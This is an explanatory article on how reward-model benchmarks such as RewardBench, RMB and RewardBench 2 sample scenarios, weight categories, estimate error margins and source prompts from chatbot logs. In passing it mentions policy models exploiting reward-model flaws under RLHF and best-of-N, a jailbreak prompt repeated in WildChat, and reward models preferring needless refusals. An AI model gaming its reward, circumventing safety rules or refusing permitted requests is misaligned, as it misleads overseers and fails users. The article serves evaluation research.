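# How reward-model benchmarks cover real-world preferences: scenarios, prompts and the reliability of labels

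## What does a reward-model benchmark measure, and how can its prompts mislead?

A reward model is a program that scores an answer to a prompt, as a stand-in for a judgment of the answer's quality. Companies that build chatbots use these scores late in development, once a language model can already write fluently, to steer it towards answers people want. Nobody has a formula for a good reply to a question about a tenancy dispute, or for a tactful one to someone in grief, so developers collect examples in which one answer is better than another and fit a reward model to them. A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of such examples, reserved for testing. It produces a percentage that developers use to choose among reward models.

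The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better ("chosen") and the other worse ("rejected"). The label may come from a person, a language model, or an automatic check such as running code. To build a reward model, engineers usually copy an existing language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on many preference pairs.

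### From preference pairs to a score

The training rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two answers, and r(x, y) for the score of an answer. Then:

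P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability that a labeller picks answer 1 is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of both scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for a single pair is log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score)). Confident mistakes therefore get a large penalty, about 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by two points, compared with 0.13 when it leads by two.

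The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt changes no probability. This is harmless when the answers being compared respond to the same prompt, but developers also use reward models to filter training data, which means comparing answers across thousands of prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained matched reward models with and without an extra term that tied each prompt's average score to its average human rating. In the larger of their two model sizes, the version without the term was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). But when each version selected the top 30% of answers from a pool covering 1,123 prompts, the version without the term kept answers rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference is small, but choosing between the two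 versions by their accuracy within prompts would have meant choosing the worse one for filtering.

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy model, answers prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many repetitions, any type of answer that the reward model overrates tends to become more frequent.

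Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy model. The system generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N makes the batch more likely to contain a correct answer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that it also makes the batch more likely to contain an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

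Leaderboards often list LLM judges alongside these models. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers, usually with written criteria. It needs no training on preference pairs, but it costs more to run per answer, and its judgment can depend on which answer comes first. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test for legal work, deals with this by running each pair twice with the order swapped and averaging the results. The benchmark also includes a type between reward models and LLM judges, language models fine-tuned to write judgments. A policy model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also score answers. DPO trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the change it makes to an answer's probability can serve as the score.

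### One item, and then the percentage

In an invented item, the prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The chosen answer works. The rejected answer looks almost identical but starts with zero as the largest number so far, so it fails on a list of negative numbers. If a reward model gives the working function 2.1 and the faulty one 1.4, the item counts as a win because the chosen answer has the higher score. It would count as a loss if the scores were reversed.

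Pairwise accuracy is the share of items on which the reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. A model that guesses gets about 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, scores of 2.1 and 1.4 correspond to 67% confidence in the higher-scored response, but the item would count the same at 51% or 99%. You also can't infer from accuracy how often each kind of prompt comes up outside the test, because the benchmark's designers choose which prompts to include.

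### The first RewardBench

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, released *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark of this type, in March 2024. According to Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), developers had until then mostly tested reward models on held-out portions of older preference data. Human annotators disagreed so often on that data that accuracy topped out at 60 to 70%. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a checkable reason for preferring one answer, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. They assembled 2,985 pairs in four categories and 23 subsets, largely from existing test sets.

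| Category | Items | Share of items | Subsets | What the pairs contrast | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 12% | 5 | Strong and weak replies to open-ended requests | AlpacaEval, MT Bench |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 15% | 6 | Good replies and plausible ones that are worse or miss the request | MT Bench, LLMBar |
| Safety | 740 | 25% | 5 | Refusals and harmful answers; useful answers and needless refusals | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, an Ai2 set of refusals |
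| Reasoning | 1,431 | 48% | 7 | Correct and faulty code; correct and faulty mathematics | HumanEvalPack, PRM800K |

Code makes up 984 items, a third of the total, in six subsets of 164, one for each programming language. There is no category for requests such as giving advice or editing a letter. These can appear only among the Chat items, where the category average doesn't show a model's accuracy on them separately.

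Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made this their main complaint in *RMB*, a later benchmark with a much longer list of scenarios. A scenario is a kind of request with its own standard for a good answer. They note that people want a summary to be concise but may not want that of a story. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a flat refusal, whereas a message about self-harm also calls for some care for the writer. A reward model could learn one of these standards and miss the other, and scores on four broad categories would not show the gap.

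Frick and colleagues objected that RewardBench lacked diverse human preferences, and that rejected answers made by deliberately spoiling good ones differ from the mistakes a policy model makes on its own. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor from largely the same team, moved away from prompts borrowed from tests of language models. If the same prompts appear in the reward-model benchmark and in the later test of the policy model, the overlap may partly explain a correlation between the two scores. The original paper had already acknowledged several of these problems, including the shortage of human preference data and the unknown link between its scores and the results of training. Recent work has largely moved on to other benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, reports results on RewardBench 2, RMB and JudgeBench, among others.

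In ordinary use, programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as of June 2025, and practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, for 29%, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar pattern in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with practical guidance first and technical help well behind. These figures probably understate technical work. OpenAI's usage page, *Signals individual data* (2026), carries that warning about its own data, which exclude business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. A firm building a coding assistant would also be right to want a larger share of coding prompts than the average ChatGPT user sends. The sensible mix depends on what the policy model is for, which is a reason to be suspicious of any single headline number.

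### The score is a weighted average

Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of a model's accuracy on each scenario. If every item counts equally, each scenario's weight is its share of the items. RewardBench instead averaged its four categories equally and, within Reasoning, gave code and mathematics equal weight. Code was a third of the items but counted for only an eighth of the four-category score, and one Chat item affected that score about five and a half times as much as one code item. This weighting is defensible, but it reflects a judgement about what matters that the final score doesn't show.

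The mix of prompts in a benchmark can change which reward model ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, reward model A is right on 90% of homework-type prompts and 60% of prompts asking for advice, while reward model B is right on 78% of both. If the benchmark is 80% homework and 20% advice, A scores 84% and B scores 78%. If real requests are 30% homework and 70% advice, A is right on only 69% of them, while B is still right on 78%.

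| | Homework | Advice | Benchmark mix (80% homework) | Real use (30% homework) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 69% |
| Model B | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

Model A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 on the benchmark and beats B by six points. In real use, A scores 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69 and loses by nine. The two models tie when homework makes up exactly 60% of requests. A developer who trusted the benchmark would pick the model that does worse in real use, even though no label is wrong and no prompt is badly written.

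Publishing the accuracy for each scenario helps a good deal, because developers can then apply their own weights. But scores for scenarios with few items are noisy. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with this mix, A's 60% on advice is based on 200 items and has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With only 20 advice items, the standard error would be 11 points, and giving them more weight would magnify the noise. Reweighting can't help if the benchmark contains no advice prompts at all.

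Such reversals occur among real reward models. In the RewardBench results, Starling-RM-34B leads Qwen1.5-14B-Chat by 97% to 57% on Chat but trails it by 57% to 70% on Chat Hard, so their order depends on how much each category counts. The same problem affected the leaderboard's overall ranking. The average included a fifth section at half weight, made up of older preference sets on which most models did worse, and some models had no result for it. Haoxiang-Wang pointed out in *Separate Scores*, a post on the leaderboard's discussion page, that this favoured the models with the missing result. The reward model ArmoRM ranked below Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM when its average included the section, but led by 90.8 to 89.0 on the four main categories alone.

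Switching benchmarks can also reverse the ranking of two models. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o acting as an LLM judge. On RMB, GPT-4o came first overall and ArmoRM was well behind, including on the plain pairwise items. The mix of scenarios is one possible explanation. Another is that RMB's labels came from GPT-4, a close relative of GPT-4o, which may have worked in GPT-4o's favour.

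Larger studies of general language-model benchmarks give some idea of how much the mix matters. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the items of 54 benchmarks by subject and tested 15 models on a sample of them. The order of 29.5% of model pairs reversed between science questions and questions on art and sports. *BenchScope* (2026) randomly weighted six benchmarks 10,000 times, and the top model changed in 38% of the draws. Dropping one of the six left the overall ranking nearly intact (a rank correlation of 0.946, where 1 means an identical order), but the leader fell to fourth. Reward models may be more or less stable. If they behave similarly, a benchmark with a skewed mix will still separate strong models from weak ones, but it will be least dependable for picking the single best one, which is usually what a developer wants.

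Anyone who builds a reward-model benchmark has to choose which scenarios to include and in what proportions, which prompts represent each scenario, which answers to compare, and who or what supplies the labels.

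## How do designers divide real-world use into scenarios?

Designers have organised benchmarks by task, by the skill they test in a reward model, and by the qualities on which each answer is rated. Suppose a user pastes in a tenancy agreement and asks for a summary that their grandmother could follow. A designer sorting by task would file the request under summarisation. Another might file it under factual accuracy, because the item tests whether a reward model can spot that the rejected answer gets the notice period wrong. A third might ignore the type of request and rate each answer separately for correctness, length and other qualities. The choice determines what a developer can learn from a low score.

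### Tasks, skills and qualities

RMB is the main example of division by task. Zhou and colleagues' reason is that the standard for a good answer changes with the context, an idea they trace to older work in psychology and sociology. They started from a list of tasks that OpenAI researchers published in 2022 and arrived at 12 tasks, which they split into 37 helpfulness scenarios. Open question answering alone has six, from factual questions to personal advice. Many of the scenario descriptions include a separate standard. A technical translation must get the terminology right, whereas a literary one should keep the style of the original and adapt it to the reader's culture. Casual conversation should keep the exchange going, and supportive conversation should show empathy.

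Another 12 scenarios, based on the categories of the safety filter Llama Guard, cover harmlessness. Eleven are types of harm, such as violent crime, privacy and hate, and the twelfth covers cases that combine two or more of these types.

RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) divides its prompts by skill into six domains: factuality, precise instruction following (for example, ending every sentence with an emoji), mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the user's question) and ties (questions with several equally good answers). A factuality item may concern cricket or chemistry, since the subject matters less than whether the reward model detects the mistake.

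Dividing a benchmark by skill helps people who train reward models, because a weakness in one skill can often be traced to the training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two different preference datasets. The best model trained on the Tulu data scored 74.3% on factuality and 71.3% on focus, while the best trained on the Skywork data scored 62.9% and 93.7%. Their overall averages were only about three points apart (63.5 and 66.7), so the averages alone would have hidden most of the difference. But none of the six domains in RewardBench 2 tests whether a reply to a grieving person strikes the right tone, so a developer of a companionship app would learn little about that from the scores.

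The third approach divides by dimension of preference, meaning a quality that an answer can have more or less of. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, motivate this approach with an example in which a reward model scored two answers to a question about mitochondria. It gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer and −0.92 to a long, wrong one. We can't tell from these scores whether the model was responding to correctness, length, or both.

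MRMBench, by Huo and colleagues, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Before a reward model outputs its score, it turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model and train a small classifier to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from those numbers, instead of using preference pairs. High accuracy means that the representation contains the information, but it doesn't prove that the final score depends on it, since the last layer may give it almost no weight.

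No reward model ranked high on every dimension. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average in the main results and reached 90.9% on harmlessness, but it scored 69.9% on coherence, behind Eurus-RM-7B at 72.7%. Some dimensions also separate models poorly. In the easier version of the test, nine of the 16 listed models score between 90.7% and 91.1% on complexity, possibly because about 91% of the test answers have the same label and the classifier mostly guesses it.

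| Benchmark | Divides by | Categories | Test material per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB | Task and type of harm | 12 tasks (37 scenarios) and 12 harm scenarios | 36 to 357 prompts per task; 40 to 177 per harm scenario |
| RewardBench 2 | Skill | 6 domains | 102 to 495 prompts |
| MRMBench | Dimension of preference | 6 dimensions | 1,000 or 1,038 labelled answers |

MRMBench's six dimensions are evenly sized but less varied, because five of them use one existing dataset, HelpSteer, which rates each answer on all five. Adding a dimension in this way adds a new judgment about the same answers without adding a new kind of request.

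Designers also combine the approaches. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) criticises RewardBench's categories as too broad. It covers only writing and divides instructions by the type of requirement they contain. This focus seems sensible for a developer who already knows what the policy model is for. A general benchmark has to divide its prompts among more areas, so it has fewer for each.

### How thinly can a designer spread the prompts?

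RMB's published counts show that dividing a benchmark into more tasks leaves fewer examples in each, which makes the score for each task less precise. The table gives the number of prompts and preference pairs for each helpfulness task, with two margins of error calculated for a reward model that is right 75% of the time.

| Task | Prompts | Pairs | 95% margin, counting prompts | 95% margin, counting pairs |
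|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question answering | 357 | 1,542 | ±4.5 points | ±2.2 points |
| Reasoning | 251 | 1,235 | ±5.4 | ±2.4 |
| Code | 247 | 1,224 | ±5.4 | ±2.4 |
| Brainstorming | 232 | 949 | ±5.6 | ±2.8 |
| Generation | 229 | 1,109 | ±5.6 | ±2.5 |
| Closed question answering | 192 | 920 | ±6.1 | ±2.8 |
| Chat | 161 | 713 | ±6.7 | ±3.2 |
| Translation | 147 | 851 | ±7.0 | ±2.9 |
| Summarisation | 111 | 530 | ±8.1 | ±3.7 |
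| Rewriting | 94 | 458 | ±8.8 | ±4.0 |
| Role playing | 77 | 372 | ±9.7 | ±4.4 |
| Classification | 36 | 164 | ±14.1 | ±6.6 |

These tasks have 2,134 prompts in total and the harm scenarios have 1,021, which makes 3,155, but the paper's text gives 3,197. The pairs add up to 17,131, but the text gives over 18,000. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), a later paper that tests reward models on RMB, reports 25,845 instances in the benchmark. The gap of 42 prompts is too small to matter for the margins, but anyone reweighting RMB should count the items in the released files.

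The margins use the standard formula for a proportion, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for items drawn independently:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of independent items. For 36 prompts at 75% accuracy, this gives 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 36), or 14.1 points, so a classification score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 61% to 89%.

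The pairs should not be treated as independent, even though doing so would cut that margin by more than half. Zhou and colleagues made an average of 4.6 pairs from each classification prompt by matching answers with different ratings, so some pairs share an answer as well as a prompt. If a reward model misinterprets the prompt or scores one bad answer too highly, it will probably get several of these pairs wrong together, and the extra pairs will mostly repeat the information from the first.

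Survey statisticians have a correction for this, the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model testing:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

In this formula, m is the average number of pairs per prompt and ρ measures how alike the results within a prompt are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. For classification, it stays at 6.6 points if ρ = 0 and rises to 14.1 if ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.3, a moderate value chosen for illustration, it would be about 9.5. The prompt-based margin is therefore the most cautious estimate, and the right one depends on ρ.

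Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for grouped questions on three tests. The corrected error was 3.05 times as large as the uncorrected one on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H.

The standard formula for confidence intervals also makes them too narrow for small categories. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend methods including the Wilson interval, which performs much better on small samples. For 27 correct answers out of 36, it runs from 59% to 86%.

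A developer usually wants to compare two reward models. Because both are tested on the same prompts, part of the noise cancels out if they tend to make errors on the same ones. For two models with 75% accuracy on 36 prompts, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives a margin of error of about 14 points for the difference if their results have a correlation of 0.5. If their results were uncorrelated, the margin would be 20 points. In either case, a ten-point lead on classification could easily be due to chance.

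All this applies to the 12 tasks, but the 37 scenarios within them average only 58 prompts each, giving a margin of error of about 11 points. The two classification scenarios have just 36 prompts between them. RewardBench 2 avoids the clustering problem by using each prompt for a single item, and its domains are larger on average. At 75% accuracy, the margin would be 3.8 points for focus and 6.7 for precise instruction following. The designers got this precision by using fewer categories.

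### What did the finer division reveal?

Zhou and colleagues report that the leading reward models performed consistently across helpfulness tasks but erratically across types of harm. The evidence for this is best on plain preference pairs. The paper also gives accuracy by task on a best-of-N test, where the reward model must rank the best answer above all the others in a list. Those figures look faulty because, for all 19 models, the Code score is identical to the overall helpfulness score.

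| Pairwise accuracy | Lowest and highest helpfulness task | Lowest and highest harm scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% to 86.2% | 80.7% to 94.4% |
| Mistral-Large | 78.6% to 85.7% | 48.9% to 91.8% |

Mistral-Large, used here as an LLM judge, got 91.8% of pairs right on specialised advice, which covers medical, legal and financial matters. On sexual content it scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The 43-point gap is too large to be sampling noise, since even a conservative margin of error for the 177 sexual-content prompts is about 7 points. This is a good argument for dividing harmlessness into narrow scenarios, because readers couldn't tell from Mistral-Large's overall pairwise harmlessness score of 72.5% that it did so badly on sexual content.

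GPT-4o's results on the 12 helpfulness tasks span about nine points, and with margins like those in the table above, noise alone could produce much of that spread. The data are therefore consistent with GPT-4o being equally good at all 12 tasks, in which case we learned little about GPT-4o from dividing them. Weaker models' results varied more across the tasks.

Dividing scenarios finely also shows which categories are near-duplicates. Zhou and colleagues ranked the reward models on each harm scenario. The rankings for sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation were much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation between specialised advice and sexual content was only 0.28, so leaving one of them out of a safety test could easily change which model ranks first.

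In the paper's comparison of ten leading reward models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on helpfulness and last on harmlessness, while GPT-4o came seventh on helpfulness and first on harmlessness. The paper suggests that the two goals inherently conflict, since refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful. It adds that some LLM judges give neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety training.

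I would not build much on that number.

With only ten models, a correlation of that size is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Selecting the top models also tends to create a negative correlation even where none exists in general, because a reward model that is poor at judging harm can only reach the top of a combined ranking if it is very good at judging helpfulness, and vice versa. Across all 19 models in RMB's results, the correlation between the two best-of-N rankings is about +0.55, so reward models that do better on one mostly do better on the other. If the trade-off is real, it applies to the choice among the best models.

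### How much should each scenario count?

A plain average looks neutral, but as *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out, it assumes that the scores being averaged are alike. It also depends on where the designer happened to draw the lines. In RMB, the weight of a task changes a good deal with the unit that gets an equal share:

| Task | Equal weight per task | Equal weight per scenario | Equal weight per prompt |
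|---|---|---|---|
| Open question answering (6 scenarios) | 8.3% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Classification (2 scenarios) | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

Splitting a category gives it more influence, even if the new parts test nearly the same thing. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes this effect in older machine-learning benchmarks, where two tasks built on the same data in effect counted that data twice. RMB's harm scenarios have a similar bias. Three scenarios about sex (sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content) rank reward models similarly and together contain 385 of the 1,021 harm prompts, or 38%. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes making near-duplicate tasks share their weight, but choosing how to measure the similarity between tasks is another judgement.

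Still, equal weights are easy to understand and stop the largest category from dominating the average. Malik and colleagues weight their six domains equally, and *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) does the same with the seven parts of a benchmark for AI agents. The loss of precision can be small. For RMB's helpfulness tasks, weighting each task equally would give the average a margin of error of about 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 if every prompt counted equally, although the 36 classification prompts would then account for 28% of the variance.

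Weighting each scenario equally, rather than each prompt, can change how models rank. On RewardBench 2, which weights scenarios equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7. If each prompt counted equally, QRM-Gemma would lead by 83.0 to 80.4, because it is strong on safety and focus, which have many prompts, and weak on precise instruction following, which has few.

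Designers can instead weight scenarios by their share of real use. This suits developers who want the policy model to satisfy the average user and who have logs for estimating those shares. But rare, dangerous requests would then barely affect the score. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a reward model could fail on all of them and lose only one percentage point.

Designers can also weight scenarios by stakes, multiplying each scenario's share of use by how bad a mistake would be. If misjudging a harmful request is 50 times as bad as misjudging an ordinary one, and harmful requests make up 1% of use, they get a weight of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99), or about a third. But nobody can measure the factor of 50, and a developer of a children's tutor and a developer of a coding tool would reasonably choose different numbers.

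RMB's overall score gives harmlessness half the weight, far more than the likely share of requests where harmlessness is a concern. This weighting is in effect a judgement about how much harmful responses matter. GPT-4o ranks first with 73.8%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 70.6%, but Claude would rank first if helpfulness made up more than about 71% of the score.

All this strengthens the case for letting users choose the weights, provided that the benchmark publishes each scenario's score with its margin and number of prompts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) treats a benchmark as separate scores that users combine with their own weights. A developer who fears one bad failure more than many small ones could look at the lowest score instead. A public leaderboard will still need a default ranking, which will be fragile if models rank differently in different scenarios.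 *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Zhang and Hardt, who used a theorem about voting systems to show a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking.

### Does a list of scenarios amount to coverage?

Coverage means how much of the range of real requests a benchmark samples, and in what proportions. A list of 49 scenarios is only partial evidence of coverage, because it names the categories but doesn't show how much of each one the benchmark samples, or in what proportions. Naming the categories still helps. Without one for translation, for example, it would be easy to miss that a reward model is bad at judging translations.

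The prompts in an RMB category can differ from what its name suggests. In one of the paper's examples of "supportive conversation", a user says that something is very hard to use and asks why, without saying what it is. The chosen answer lists ten reasons why products can be difficult to use, and the rejected answer asks what the user is referring to. Many people would prefer the rejected answer. A reward model could also get this item right without being able to recognise a kind reply to a person in distress. A single example can't show how common such items are, but a developer who cares about emotional support should read the prompts in that category before trusting its score.

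A list also reflects the outlook of whoever wrote it. RMB's tasks derive from a 2022 taxonomy, made before people commonly used language models as agents that carry out long jobs with software tools, and none of the tasks covers that use. GPT-4 helped to sort the prompts and was told it could mark a request as "others" if none of the 12 tasks fitted, but the published counts have no such category. Requests that the taxonomy doesn't name, which matter most in a test of coverage, are therefore hard to find in the results.

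Code makes up 11.6% of RMB's helpfulness prompts, well above its share of ChatGPT messages but much closer to that share than in the first RewardBench. None of RMB's 12 tasks corresponds to practical guidance, the largest use of ChatGPT. Such requests are presumably spread across open question answering, brainstorming and reasoning, so a developer would have to sort the prompts again to measure how well a reward model handles them or to give them the weight they have in real use.

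## Where do the prompts come from, and what does filtering remove?

Benchmark designers take prompts from the logs of public chatbots, from platforms where people vote on chatbots' answers, and from existing test sets, or they write their own. Logs come closest to ordinary use, because the people typing wanted something done, but they don't record which of two answers was better. Voting platforms supply both prompts and verdicts, but their visitors know they are comparing chatbots, and some presumably type riddles to catch the models out. Test sets have checkable answers, but they consist mostly of exam questions and exercises, and the developers of language models know them well. Designers can also write prompts to fill a gap they have noticed. Malik and colleagues did this for the 102 prompts in RewardBench 2's ties domain, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, because real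 users rarely ask questions with a known list of equally good answers.

### Whose requests are in the logs?

RMB and RewardBench 2 both draw on *WildChat*, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by offering the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models. Users needed no account, and people shared the link on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that the collection may overrepresent technical users, members of certain Reddit communities, and people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that knew who they were.

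The anonymity seems to have affected what users wrote. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and of the messages OpenAI's filter flagged, it classed 89% as sexual. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, coding accounted for 6.7% of English opening prompts, less than one might expect from Hugging Face's visitors, and "assisting or creative writing" accounted for 61.9%.

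Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger, later release of WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using the same language model to classify both sets of conversations. By late summer 2024 the two had little in common:

| Type of request | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 11.6% | 55.3% |
| Looking up a simple fact | 49.2% | 16.6% |
| Gathering information on a more complex question | 19.2% | 11.3% |

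WildChat's users resembled the most active Copilot users more than the occasional ones, and Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use. Copilot is an imperfect comparison, because it is offered alongside a search engine and attracts quick factual questions. Hicke and Tomlinson also found batches of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation, that appear to have been sent by programs. They used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of these prompts, so the earlier release that RMB used should contain far fewer of them.

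OpenAI's figures for writing fall between those for the two sets of logs. In the September 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, writing of all kinds fell from 36% of consumer messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, still below the combined share of the two information categories in either set of logs. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's categories differ from those in the table. OpenAI's researchers also ran their classifiers on 100,000 WildChat messages and published the results, so a benchmark designer could redo the comparison with one set of categories.

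The people using chatbots have changed as well. Among ChatGPT users whose first names suggest a gender, about 80% had a masculine name in the months after the launch in late 2022, compared with 48% in June 2025. Weekly users doubled from almost 350 million in late 2024 to more than 700 million in July 2025, so more than half of the July 2025 users probably arrived after RMB's logs ended in May 2024. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025. By February 2026, 44% of American adults reported using ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). Visitors to a free demonstration page in 2023 represent that population poorly. They also had to agree twice to have their chats published, which gave anyone with a medical report or a legal problem a good reason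 to go elsewhere.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, uses prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations, gives some idea of these visitors. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the conversations came from the Arena and from a demo of Vicuna, an early chatbot. Their messages averaged 70 tokens, against 296 in WildChat (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word). *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for mapping such logs, reports a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat. The choice between these logs therefore changes a benchmark's mix of requests even before filtering.

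### RMB: short, English and difficult

Zhou and colleagues kept only English conversations, except for translation. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of the same WildChat release, counts 478,498 English transcripts out of 1,039,785, so this rule alone excludes about 54% of the conversations. It removes most requests from Russian and Chinese speakers and many from people who mix languages. For example, one WildChat user asked in Chinese for a short English dialogue about stress between a student and a psychologist. This request would probably have been excluded because it isn't quite translation.

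Conversations also had to contain fewer than 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words, and fewer than five turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The length limit removes conversations in which people paste in a long contract or a thesis chapter. This is a drawback for a benchmark with a summarisation task, because long documents are the ones people most need shortened. The turn limit removes conversations in which people draft a letter with the chatbot and then revise it six times. These are a minority, as 59% of WildChat conversations have only one turn and 3.7% have more than ten. But RMB hardly tests whether a reward model can score a late revision against everything the user asked for earlier.

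Zhou and colleagues next removed near-duplicates, using a program called SentenceBERT to compare the meaning of texts. In WildChat, 211 users sent the same jailbreak prompt, a text designed to talk a model out of its safety rules, 3,903 times. Without this step, a few persistent people could supply a large part of the harmful requests. But removing near-duplicates also means that a request typed by 10,000 people counts no more than a request typed by one, so the proportions of tasks in RMB don't show how often users ask for each of them.

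The language models GPT-4 and Qwen-2-72B and a human checker then sorted the helpfulness prompts into tasks and scenarios. For harmful requests, two versions of Llama Guard replaced the language models. This sorting works badly when users change the subject. One WildChat user asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed and then, in the same conversation, asked for code to split a bill. A single category would fit only one of those requests. RMB also has no category for requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because its harmlessness scenarios all describe real types of harm. It therefore has no separate score for whether a reward model prefers needless refusals.

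The last filter selects for difficulty. Zhou and colleagues had Vicuna-7B, a small and by then outdated model, answer each helpfulness prompt, and dropped the prompt if the answer scored more than 4 out of 5. They dropped a harmful request if an early Mistral model, which had weak safeguards, responded safely. This removes ordinary, easy requests and blatantly harmful ones.

Filtering out easy prompts makes labels more reliable, because answers are hard to rank when every model answers well. But a reward model still has to score answers to easy prompts when developers use it for training. Leaving these prompts out can reverse the ranking of two reward models, as a skewed mix of tasks can, because the one that is more accurate on easy prompts gets no credit for it.

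### RewardBench 2: clean prompts with defensible answers

Malik and colleagues started from WildChat conversations that had not yet been released. They annotated the prompts with QuRater, a model built to select high-quality training text, identified topics with a classifier, and inspected the results by hand. This gave about 3,000 prompts, which further checks reduced to 1,865. Of these, 1,313 (70%) come from WildChat users. Malik and colleagues added an instruction to 160 of those, such as to answer without the letter u, so about 62% of the benchmark consists of requests as people typed them.

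Quality filtering probably removes untidy prompts. Zhao and colleagues list a real example, "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". It contains no question, so the chatbot has to guess whether the user wants a checklist, a price or a warning. People often write like this, and a good reward model should distinguish a sensible guess from a poor one.

Each domain then has rules of its own, most of which exist to make sure that one answer is clearly right:

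| Domain | Prompts | Source | What its rules exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | WildChat | Questions on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about the accurate answer |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | WildChat, plus an added instruction | Prompts that the added instruction didn't suit |
| Mathematics | 183 | WildChat | Problems on which the models did not produce both a right answer and three wrong ones |
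| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing dataset | Subjective or underspecified requests, requests for things a text model can't do, and requests that treat the model as human |
| Focus | 495 | WildChat | Nothing beyond the general screening |
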